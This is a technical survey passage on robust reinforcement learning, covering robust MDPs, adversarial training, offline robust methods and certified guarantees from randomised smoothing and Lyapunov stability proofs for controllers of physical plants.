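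Adapting the disturbance size to the situation worked better still. In this method, a network learns how much return the policy can still expect after a disturbance of each size. The adversary usually stays within a size that preserves a chosen share of the difference between the expected return without disturbance and under the strongest one. If those returns are 100 and 20, a share of 0.6 means the disturbance must leave an expected return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The adversary can then use large disturbances where the robot can recover and small ones where a mistake would end the task. With a share of 0.6, the policy did better than those trained with fixed or random sizes at every disturbance size tested, and kept more of its undisturbed return. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and three training runs per setting.

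Most of these methods also assume that every sensor has the same error limit, although a real machine may combine a precise joint encoder with a drifting pressure gauge. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead gives each sensor its own limit, which can change with the state, and uses these limits to test policies already trained for robustness. If a single limit is too small for the gauge, training leaves out the gauge's larger errors. If it is too large for the encoder, the policy learns to respond too little to accurate readings.

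## Can training prepare a policy for a system that behaves differently?

Training against false readings does not prepare a policy for a plant that has itself changed, for example because of a heavier load or a worn pump. One remedy is to specify a set of possible plants and look for the policy that does best in the least favourable one. Another is to train in a simulator whose properties keep changing, or against an adversary that pushes on the machine.

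### Planning for the least favourable plant

An ordinary MDP has one table of transition probabilities. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set, which is a collection of tables, any of which might describe the real plant. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

the lowest R(π, P) over all tables P in the set,

where R(π, P) is the expected return. Designers usually start from a nominal model, which is their best estimate of the plant, and include every table within a chosen distance of it.

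If the set limits each state and action separately, the best achievable worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′)V(s′)].

U(s, a) is the set of permitted distributions of the next state after action a in state s. The equation differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum. Repeated updates still converge to the solution, as they did for disturbed readings.

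Suppose action A leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 9. Action B always leads to an outcome worth 8.5. An ordinary planner chooses A. A robust planner allows for up to 0.1 of probability to move among the outcomes that are possible under the nominal model. In the worst case, A succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected value is 8. B has only one possible outcome, so it is still worth 8.5, and the robust planner chooses it. If the nominal model is right, choosing B yields 0.5 less on average. B is better only if A's true chance of success is below 0.85.

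### What rectangularity assumes

The equation depends on (s, a)-rectangularity, the assumption that "nature", the field's name for whatever determines the plant, can choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action. A planner can then solve many small problems instead of one large one.

Without such structure, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Grand-Clément's proof uses a plant with a reward in only one state and an uncertainty set that links the transitions out of different states. In the worst plant, the system takes as long as possible to return to the rewarded state. Deciding whether it can visit every other state exactly once before returning is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-hard problem.

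Rectangularity makes planning cautious because it allows combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose a drone flies out and back along a route with a steady wind blowing along it in an unknown direction. Each leg takes 13 minutes against the wind and 8 with it, so the round trip takes 21 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, for a total of 26 minutes. If the drone's battery lasts 24 minutes, the planner would reject the trip even though it is safe.

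An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose a cooling valve has two positions, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. The policy chooses a position every second step and receives a reward of 1 on the next step if it chose correctly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that knew the right position would receive a total discounted reward of 4.7.

Under (s, a)-rectangularity, nature can make each position fail separately, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. The weaker assumption of s-rectangularity lets nature choose separately for each state but links the actions within a state. If one position works with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, tossing a coin to choose between them earns 2.4 whatever p is. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the coin toss helps only under s-rectangularity because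 nature must then choose the plant before seeing the action, whereas under (s, a)-rectangularity it in effect sees the action first.

If p must be exactly 0 or 1, a policy with memory can do better still. It guesses once, observes whether the room cools, and chooses correctly from then on, which earns 4.3. But if p can take any value, it could be ½. Past results would then not help the policy choose, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.4.

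*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes another compromise, r-rectangularity, in which a limited number of underlying factors determine all the transitions. It can represent some links between states that the other two assumptions leave out.

### Three ways to measure a change in the plant

The set also depends on how the designer measures distance from the nominal model. Total variation distance, used earlier to compare action probabilities, is also the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence depends on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and is infinite if the new distribution includes an outcome that had zero probability under the old one. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so it requires a measure of distance between outcomes.

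The table applies these measures to actions A and B. Each budget reduces A's value to 8. In the Wasserstein row, the distance between two outcomes is their difference in value.

| Uncertainty set | Worst value of A | Worst value of B | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8.5 | A |
| Total variation 0.1, nominal outcomes only | 8 | 8.5 | B |
| Total variation 0.1, any outcome from 0 to 10 | 8 | 7.65 | A |
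| KL divergence 0.044 | 8 | 8.5 | B |
| Wasserstein distance 1 | 8 | 7.5 | A |

B looks safe only if the set excludes outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model. The sets also differ in how likely a rare failure can become. A failure with a nominal probability of 1% can reach up to 11% under the total variation budget in the table, but only about 5% under the KL budget.

Many physical changes shift every outcome slightly. If a room that would certainly have reached 22 °C now reaches 22.5 °C, the Wasserstein distance is half a degree, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Wasserstein sets therefore suit such changes better, but they are harder to use with neural networks. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, note that finding the worst distribution usually requires approximations, which can make training too cautious.

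### How much data does robust learning need?

Robust learning needs data only from the nominal plant, because the designer specifies the set around it. The usual theory assumes a simulator that can supply an independent next state for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning then needs about

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to come within ε of the best return, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a total variation set with budget σ, Chi and colleagues give

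SA/((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε²).

At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the ordinary requirement. The robust requirement is lower because nature can send the plant to its worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the policy does. The values of the best and worst states can therefore differ by only about 9, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

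Training with other uncertainty sets can require more data. One example is a set defined by chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each probability. With a budget of 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the known lower bound on the data needed is about 100 times the ordinary requirement.

For KL sets, the requirement also depends on p, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model, because nature can make a rare outcome more likely. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, greatly narrow the range of possible answers. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.001 and a KL budget of 0.04, the best earlier upper bound was 100,000 times the ordinary requirement. Theirs is about 220 times, and their lower bound is about 4 times. (All these comparisons ignore constants and logarithmic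 factors.)

If the KL budget is at least log(1/p), or 6.9 in this example, the worst-case model can assign probability 1 to any possible outcome. Training then prepares the policy for the worst sequence of possible events, regardless of their exact probabilities. The learner only has to find out which outcomes are possible, which takes about 1/p samples for each state and action.

Learning in a live plant can be much harder than learning from such a simulator. Suppose the nominal plant never enters the state "pump failed", but some plants in the uncertainty set do. A robust policy must handle this failure, but the learner never observes it. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that the data requirement can then grow exponentially. They therefore assume that every plant in the set allows only outcomes that are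 possible in the nominal plant. This assumption makes learning feasible but excludes entirely new kinds of failure.

### Randomising the simulator and adapting in use

Most simulators let designers change properties such as mass, friction and delay, but do not provide a table of transition probabilities. In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a range for each property, and the simulator draws new values at the start of each episode. An ordinary algorithm then trains one policy on all these episodes. The method is easy to add to existing training and can keep realistic links between states. In the drone example, the simulator would draw one wind for the whole trip.

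Training prepares a policy only for changes that the randomisation ranges cover. Randomising a robot's mass, for instance, does not train the policy to cope with a delay. If the ranges are too wide, a policy without memory may have to compromise between plants that need different actions.

Online adaptation avoids some of this compromise by using the plant's recent behaviour to choose actions. A policy with memory, such as Eschmann and colleagues' small quadrotor network, can do this without changing its weights. Another approach explicitly estimates properties such as mass and passes them to the policy. Engineers can also retrain the policy while it is in service, but this is slower and brings back the risk of losing plasticity.

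In the valve example, remembering the first result raises the guaranteed return from 2.4 to 4.3, but the first guess is still wrong half the time. If one wrong guess could overheat the servers, adapting afterward would be too late. If the working position changed at random before each choice, remembering the result would not help.

### Adversarial forces

Random draws may rarely produce the most harmful combination of events. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an adversary to find it. The policy and the adversary both act on the plant at each step. For example, the policy moves a robot's joints while the adversary pushes its body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's.

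Such an adversary can be too effective for the policy to learn anything. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated walker often ended up with its torso low and its speed near zero, so it got little practice at walking.

Their remedy adds a risk score R to the adversary's objective, making the adversary's reward −(r + R), where r is the policy's reward. The score rises when a quantity such as torso height passes a danger threshold. Suppose the policy's reward is 0.8 per step when the robot is walking and 0.1 when it is lying down. An ordinary adversary receives −0.8 and −0.1, so it benefits from keeping the robot down. If lying down has a risk score of 0.8, the adversary receives −0.9 when the robot is down, so it does better by disturbing a robot that is still walking.

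In five training runs on the walker, weakening the attack in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk. Strengthening the attack in those states severely destabilised training. The designer has to know which readings signal danger, and this is easier for a walking robot than for an unfamiliar plant.

Wu and colleagues also found that the adversary's disturbances bias the value estimates downwards. Their underlying algorithm, SAC, trains two estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating returns. If the two are 100 and 60, the lower one is 20 below their average. The disturbances widen such gaps, so the researchers penalise disagreements that are large relative to the typical size of the values.

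### Disturbed actions

An adversary can also alter the policy's actions, which imitates worn gears, sticking valves and similar faults. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier models by Tessler and colleagues. In one, the adversary's action has a fixed probability of replacing the policy's. In the other, the plant receives a weighted mixture of the two actions.

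The first model is also a robust MDP. If the adversary takes over with probability 0.1, it can shift at most 10% of any next state's probability to other states. It can shift that probability only to states that some available action could produce, so the uncertainty set is smaller and often more realistic than a full total variation set.

Nie and colleagues instead allow the adversary to change each action by up to ε. Their method learns a worst-case value for each action by moving its estimate towards

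r + γ × min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ),

where a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the disturbance. A gradient search looks for the worst δ, so the method needs no separate adversary and no extra episodes to train one.

Suppose a throttle setting of 0.5 has a value of 10, but a setting of 0.6 stalls the engine and has a value of 0. A setting of 0.3 has a value of 9, and every setting within 0.1 of it has a value of at least 8. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case values are 0 for 0.5 and 8 for 0.3, so the robust policy chooses 0.3.

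Nie and colleagues train a policy on a weighted combination of ordinary and worst-case value. When the two objectives would change the policy's parameters in opposing directions, one version of their algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update. They report that their method makes policies more robust to several kinds of action disturbance while maintaining ordinary performance.

### Robust learning from a fixed log

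Training from a log adds the problem of overestimated values for untried actions to that of a changed plant. Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), a 2022 method by Panaganti and colleagues, addresses the change in the plant with a total variation set. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly calculates a target value for each log entry and fits a function to these targets. RFQI uses worst-case targets, which it can calculate without searching through every plant in the set. For a total variation budget σ, the worst-case expected value of the next state is

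max over α of {E[min(V, α)] − σ(α − V_min)},

where E is the average over next states in the nominal plant and V_min is the lowest value of any state. For action A, the best α is 10, which gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A log with one next state per entry is enough to estimate this average across many entries.

The formula for a KL set with budget δ is

max over λ ≥ 0 of {−λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ}.

For action A and a budget of 0.044, the best λ is about 12.3, which gives 8.55 − 0.55 = 8. This formula takes the logarithm of an average, so it needs several next states for the same state and action, which logs of continuous readings almost never contain. With only one next state, the first term is just the value of that state, the best λ is zero, and the correction for the worst case disappears.

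*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by generating the missing next states. Its algorithm, distributionally robust soft actor-critic, trains a variational autoencoder, a type of generative network, to produce plausible next states for each recorded state and action. Another network outputs a suitable λ for each state-action pair, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each one. The algorithm uses the KL formula to calculate worst-case targets, then improves the policy as ordinary SAC does.

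Cui and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks, each from a log of a million steps, and then changed the plant, the readings or the actions. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Change in the test | Result for DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Cart and pole | Noise with standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3 in the readings | Over 75% better than SAC |
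| Lunar lander | Engine power changed by 20% | Average reward of 240, with all other methods below 180 |
| Reaching arm | Noise in the readings | Best at every noise level |
| Half-cheetah | Rear damping changed by up to 50% | Stayed above 6,300, while SAC fell below 5,950 |

When the lander had 30% less engine power, DR-SAC's average reward was 9.8 times SAC's. The ratio is this large partly because SAC's reward was close to zero. If DR-SAC scored no more than its 240 at the smaller change, SAC scored at most about 25. The difference was much smaller on the half-cheetah.

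The theory does not fully explain these gains. The pendulum simulator is deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Changing the pendulum's length changes that next state, so no KL set around the true nominal plant contains the altered one. In practice, the set surrounds the generative network's estimate, which spreads probability over nearby states. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the network's imprecision.

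The researchers also chose the KL budget by trying several values and keeping the one that produced the most robust policy. On the pendulum, they tried ten budgets and kept 0.5. An engineer who does not know how the plant will change cannot choose the budget this way.

RFQI was sometimes about as robust as DR-SAC, but it took 93 to 238 minutes to train on the three tasks with reported times, compared with 4 to 36 for DR-SAC and 2 to 16 for SAC. It did badly on the pendulum and half-cheetah even when the system was unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest that the logs may be the cause, because 30% to 50% of the logged actions were random and the tested version of RFQI stays close to logged behaviour. Such varied logs suit SAC, but they are very different from the records of cautious operation that Zhan and colleagues had to use in their data centre.

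### Generating harmful but plausible conditions

Another way to train a policy from a fixed log is to treat a learned model of the plant as an adversary. The algorithm adjusts the model to lower the current policy's simulated return, with a penalty for fitting the log poorly. It then improves the policy in the adjusted model and repeats the cycle. Because of the penalty, the algorithm can change the model only slightly where the log has many examples, but much more where it has few. The policy is therefore trained on pessimistic estimates for actions that are rare in the log, but engineers cannot tell from the log how far the plant might change later.

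Wen and colleagues apply a similar idea to predicting the workload of a cloud service that runs language models. An operator uses each prediction to decide how much computing capacity to reserve, because too little harms the service and too much wastes energy. Their adversary is a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps.

Training alternates between the two models. The diffusion model learns to generate workloads that lead the predictor to costly decisions, while a penalty keeps it close to the real data. The penalty's weight rises if the diffusion model's error on the real data exceeds a budget and falls otherwise. The predictor then trains on the generated workloads. Unlike a KL set, this method can produce workloads that never appeared in the records.

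The predictors were trained on 751 sequences of conversation traffic from 2023. The seven test datasets included later traffic and requests for computer code. The table gives regret, the shortfall from the best possible result as a fraction of that result.

| Training method | Average regret | Regret on the worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Random noise added | 0.29 | 0.56 |
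| Random values blanked out | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Worst case in a KL set | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Worst case in a Wasserstein set | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Worst case from the diffusion model | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The diffusion method also did best on new data similar to the training set, with a regret of 0.05 compared with 0.13 for training on the original data alone. Part of its advantage may therefore come from more varied examples, not only from preparing for a shift. Training took 4,900 seconds instead of about 2,100 and used far more memory, but the finished predictor was no slower.

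Average regret was lowest with a budget of about 0.03 and rose with smaller or larger budgets. The experiment leaves out a difficulty of control, because the predictor's decisions do not affect the next workload. In a feedback loop, harmful conditions would depend on the policy's earlier actions.

### Does a wider training distribution still optimise an average?

Domain randomisation normally maximises the average return over the simulated plants, so the resulting policy can still perform poorly in rare ones. Suppose action A has an expected return of 9 in 95% of the simulated plants and 5 in the other 5%, while action B has an expected return of 8.5 in all of them. Training selects A because its average is 8.8, even though B is much better in the rare plants. It would select B only if the designer used the rare plants in more than an eighth of the episodes. This problem matters most when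 the recorded loss from a failure is limited, for instance because the episode ends when a robot falls. If losses can grow very large, even rare failures can dominate the average.

Worst-case training over a set of distributions also optimises an average. Action A's worst-case value of 8, for instance, is an expected value. The method differs from domain randomisation mainly in that it weights the average by the least favourable probabilities in the set, rather than by weights the designer chooses.

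Wen and colleagues' results show that widening the training data can help even without a worst-case objective. Blanking out random values reduced regret on the worst dataset from 0.68 to 0.52. The KL method did only slightly better, and the Wasserstein method did worse than both forms of random variation. The diffusion method's much lower regret suggests that worst-case training is most useful when the conditions it considers include harmful ones that could plausibly occur.

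The objection is also weaker when the policy can tell the plants apart. If it can safely try A several times and remember the results, it can keep using A where it works well and switch to B elsewhere. Training for average performance then rewards doing well in both kinds of plant. The two objectives conflict most when different plants need different actions and the policy cannot identify the plant before a mistake does serious harm.

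## What reward can be guaranteed when inputs are disturbed?

Randomised smoothing can prove a minimum average return without examining the policy's network, whereas tests with adversaries cannot prove that a policy is robust. Engineers add random noise to every observation, record the policy's returns over many episodes, and use those returns to calculate a lower bound on the average return under any permitted disturbance.

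### The smoothing bound

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) developed this method for control. At every step, the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before passing it to the policy. An adversary also adds disturbances, whose ℓ2 norm over the whole episode cannot exceed a budget B. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared disturbances, so disturbances of 0.12 at one step and 0.16 at another have a combined norm of 0.2. The adversary can save its budget for critical moments or spread it over the episode.

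Suppose the policy succeeds with probability at least p when there is noise but no adversary. Kumar and colleagues prove that its probability of success against any such adversary is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. If p = 0.95, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.645. With σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the bound is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. Halving the budget raises it to 0.87, and doubling the budget lowers it to 0.36.

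The noise helps because it hides the adversary's changes. If a reading already varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, shifting it by 0.2 mostly produces values that the policy also receives without an adversary, and the recorded episodes show how well it performs on those values.

No better bound is possible from p, B and σ alone. For example, suppose a policy wins a one-step game if its noisy reading is no more than 1.645σ above the true value. Without an adversary, it wins 95% of the time. If an adversary raises the reading by σ, the remaining margin is 0.645σ and the policy wins 74% of the time, which is exactly the bound the formula gives.

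### Why a reacting adversary complicates the proof

Smoothing came from image classification, where the model receives a single input. Without an attack, the noisy image follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the true image. An attack moves the centre but leaves the shape unchanged. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the classifier that the attack harms most.

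In control, the policy's actions can reveal what noise it received, and the adversary can use this information. Suppose the adversary adds 0.1 to the second reading if the first noise was positive, and subtracts 0.1 if it was negative. Half of the joint distribution of the two readings then moves up and the other half moves down. The result is no longer a shifted copy of the original Gaussian, so the proof for classifiers does not apply.

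Kumar and colleagues first show that the adversary gains nothing by choosing at random, because some fixed rule does at least as much harm. They then work backwards from the last step. Once the earlier events are fixed, the remaining disturbances only shift a Gaussian, and the worst-case probability depends on the size of the shift, not its direction. They can therefore move the remaining budget to the step before without changing that probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one reading at the first step, which gives the formula above. In a particular plant, a later attack may do more harm than one at the first step, but no attack in any plant can push the success rate below the bound.

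### Average returns and finite samples

The same bound works for returns that can take more than two values. If the return is 0, 1 or 2, its average is the chance of at least 1 plus the chance of 2. If these chances are 0.95 and 0.80, the average is 1.75. For B = σ, the lower bounds on the two chances are 0.74 and 0.44, so the average is guaranteed to be at least 1.18.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, so the calculation must start from a cautious estimate. For counts of successes, Kumar and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact lower limit for p at a chosen confidence level. The table shows the method's effect at 95% confidence with B = σ.

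| Episodes | Successes | Lower limit for p | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.898 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 0.946 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 95% | 0.950 | 0.74 |

For returns with many possible values, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives limits that hold for every threshold at once. It subtracts

√(ln(2/α)/(2m))

from each estimated chance, where m is the number of episodes and α is the accepted risk that the limits are wrong. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the correction is 0.014, which lowers the guarantee in the running example to 0.70. The choice of method matters most for a nearly perfect policy. If all 10,000 episodes succeed and B = 2σ, Clopper–Pearson gives a guarantee of 0.92 and the inequality only 0.58.

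### Guarantees for single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give guarantees for individual actions as well as for total reward. To choose an action, their controller feeds many noisy copies of the observation to the value network, averages the estimated value of each action, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so a small disturbance cannot overturn a clear lead. If the two best actions have averages q₁ and q₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice stays the same for any disturbance with a norm below

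(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, this limit is 0.059. Adding more noise increases σ but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task. The guarantee is only that the action will not change, and that action may be a bad one.

For total reward, CROP limits the disturbance at each step to a norm of ε, so the disturbances over H steps have a combined norm of at most ε√H. Its bound on the average return is loose because it depends only on the range of possible returns. In the running example, it guarantees a success rate of 0.15, while Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.74. CROP's bound on percentiles is much tighter. If ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. The proofs of both bounds assume that the disturbances are fixed in advance, but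 Kumar and colleagues' theorem leads to the same percentile formula for an adversary that reacts.

If the plant is deterministic, CROP can also find a lower limit on the total reward of a single episode. It uses the action guarantees to identify which actions a disturbance could cause at each step, then searches the possible sequences for the lowest total reward. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give over a million sequences, so the search skips branches that cannot lower this minimum and reuses results for states it has seen before.

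### Certification by optimisation

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) treats a disturbance as a change in the probabilities of whole episodes. It calculates how far a disturbance within the budget could change these probabilities, then finds the lowest average return that any change of that size could produce by solving a convex optimisation problem with only two variables. The method uses 1,000 episodes to choose the variables and another 10,000 to calculate a bound at 99% confidence.

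Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees than policy smoothing for ℓ2 budgets, especially on the video game Freeway. These gains probably come from the different corrections for finite samples. Mu and colleagues argue that dividing returns into thresholds loses information, but with unlimited episodes, no method that uses only the recorded returns can beat the threshold bound. This is because in a one-step game whose return falls steadily as the noisy reading rises, an adversary that raises the reading by B reaches the bound at every threshold at once.

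The method also covers ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute errors. For a success rate of 0.95 and a budget equal to σ, its ℓ1 bound is 0.57, which is weaker than the policy-smoothing bound of 0.74. The policy-smoothing bound holds for every disturbance within this ℓ1 budget because a disturbance's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. A more distinctive extension covers adversaries that can change a limited number of actions. This guarantee requires the policy to sometimes choose a bad action at random, just as policy smoothing requires noise in the observations.

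| Method | Guarantee | Limit on the disturbance | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Success rate or average return over an episode | ℓ2 norm over the episode | 10,000 episodes |
| CROP, single action | Same action at one step | ℓ2 norm at that step | Many network evaluations per decision |
| CROP, sampled episodes | Average or percentile of the return over an episode | ℓ2 norm at each step | Many noisy episodes |
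| CROP, search | Lowest return of one episode in a deterministic plant | ℓ2 norm at each step | A search that can grow exponentially |
| ReCePS | Average return over an episode | ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm over the episode, or number of changed actions | 11,000 episodes and a small optimisation |

All the guarantees for return apply to episodes with a fixed maximum length. Running the episodes takes most of the computing time. On CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the calculation for each budget took 0.016 seconds with ReCePS and 0.039 seconds with policy smoothing. At the speeds that Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes take up to half an hour on CartPole and almost four hours on Freeway. Engineers can reuse the episodes for every budget, but they need new ones for each noise level.

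### Guaranteed returns and returns under attack

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues compared their guarantees with actual attacks. On CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than the return an ordinary policy achieved under attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the guarantees allowed, which could mean that the guarantees were loose or that the attacks were weak. The disturbances were chosen to work on average over 128 samples of noise, but the policy acts on a single sample, which may lead it to a different action.

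The noise level limits the reward that can be guaranteed for any CartPole policy. A policy earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 200. Even if it scored 200 in all of 10,000 noisy episodes, Kumar and colleagues' procedure could guarantee an average of only about 197 for B = σ, 112 for B = 3σ, and 6 for B = 5σ.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. The guarantee for the smoothed policy was lower than the ordinary policy's return under attack. The bound allows for a disturbance that harms all later rewards, but losing a round in Pong has little effect on the next. If an adversary disturbs the inputs by an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 in each of 25 rounds, the total norm is 1.0. The bound must then allow for a disturbance of 1.0 harming every round, although each round in this attack is disturbed by only 0.2.

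In 2021, CROP's search produced a guaranteed minimum return closer to the return measured under attack. The two were equal over a wide range of disturbance budgets, so the worst case was known exactly. On Pong, however, the guaranteed minimum was above zero only for small disturbances and low noise. Wu and colleagues also found policies with the same return under attack but very different guarantees.

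### Better policies in 2025 and 2026

The smoothing bound cannot be improved without more knowledge of the plant or policy, so recent work has looked for policies that score better under it. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the policy to widen the gap between the estimated values of its best and second-best actions. Adding this goal directly to ordinary value learning made the estimates too high, so they train a separate reference network in the usual way, and the policy learns to imitate that network's choices while widening the gap.

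On a version of CartPole in which the policy receives five successive observations, this training doubled the guaranteed return at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. The gains on video games were smaller. Returns under two kinds of attack were again higher than the guarantees. In a simulated motorway task, policies trained on noisy observations alone lost much of their return at budgets of 0.4 or more, while policies trained with both noise and the new method were unaffected. Training usually took about twice as long. For example, Freeway took 29.8 hours instead of 14.6 on a graphics processor.

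Even after this training, the smallest gap between the two best actions over 10,000 CartPole episodes was at most 0.0002, so a tiny disturbance at such moments could change the action. A guarantee that every action stays the same would be almost useless here, but a guarantee on total return can hold even if some actions change.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the optimisation method to a measure that penalises variable returns:

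(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero.

A return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise averages 9, but with β = −0.5 it scores only 4.5 on this measure, while a certain return of 8 scores 8. Li and colleagues assume that the adversary disturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for ℓ2 budgets by showing that spreading the budget over later steps cannot lower the bound.

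Training policies to avoid risk generally raised their guarantees, including those for the ordinary average. In a simulated lunar landing, the guarantees improved as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues explain this pattern with the example of a machine that costs 2 to repair before it breaks down and 5 afterwards. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. An overcautious policy repairs the machine too often. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to raise such guarantees as well as calculate them, but Wang and colleagues had done both the year before.

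### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantee is calculated from recorded episodes, so it applies to the plant as it was when engineers ran them. If a worn pump later reduces the success rate under noise from 0.95 to 0.80, the guarantee for B = σ falls from 0.74 to 0.44, but the old certificate still lists 0.74. A guaranteed average also allows some episodes to fail disastrously, so showing that the plant's physical state stays within safe limits requires a different kind of proof.

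Small errors that persist can exceed the budget. An error of 0.02 in one reading has a norm of 0.10 over 24 hourly steps but 1.87 over a year. In the earlier tests on the simulated ant, the adversaries could change each of 111 readings by 0.15 at every step, so their changes could reach a norm of about 50 over 1,000 steps. For σ to equal a budget B of that size, the controller would have to add noise 50 times as large as the normal variation in the readings, and no policy could work with readings that noisy.

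The guarantee holds only while the controller adds the noise, so the plant loses some reward even without an attack. More noise can also weaken the guarantee. For B = 0.2, doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the guaranteed success rate from 0.74 to 0.87 if the policy still succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, but lowers it to 0.63 if the extra noise means the policy succeeds only 80% of the time without one. Tasks differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. Wu and colleagues found that values of σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the policies they tested on Pong, while on Freeway the guarantees of the most robust policies kept improving past σ = 1.0.

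## Can a neural-network controller be proved stable and safe?

A neural-network controller can be proved stable and safe if the system has only a few state variables, the networks are small, and engineers have a model of the plant. The proof covers every state in a region, whereas a guaranteed average return still allows some episodes to fail catastrophically. But the proof applies to the model, so its value depends on how closely the model matches the plant, its sensors and its software.

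### Stability, invariance and reachability

Suppose a plant's deviation from its target, x, grows by 20% a step without control, and a policy pushes back with 0.4 times the measured deviation. The next deviation is

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.4 × (measured x).

If the measurement is correct, x′ = 0.8x, so the deviation shrinks by a fifth at every step. The distance |x| is then a Lyapunov function, meaning a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If V always falls by at least a fixed fraction, the state must converge to the target, so convergence can be proved without following individual trajectories.

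Now suppose each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1. The error adds at most 0.04 to the next deviation, so |x′| is at most 0.8|x| + 0.04. This is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2, so the state settles within 0.2 of the target. It cannot leave that interval afterwards, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2. A set that the state never leaves once inside is forward-invariant. If a forward-invariant set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts in it is safe for ever. (Some controllers also use such sets to reject unsafe actions during operation.)

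*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument. Suppose that at each step V falls by a fraction κ and a disturbance adds at most ν. The states with V ≤ ρ then form a forward-invariant set if ρ ≥ ν/κ and the next state stays inside the region the proof covers. In the example, ν/κ = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, as before.

Reachability analysis instead calculates where the state can go in a limited number of steps. If the state starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the policy with the faulty sensor brings it to between 0.68 and 0.92 after one step and between 0.504 and 0.776 after two. The analysis needs no Lyapunov function, but it proves nothing about later steps.

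### Bounding a network's outputs

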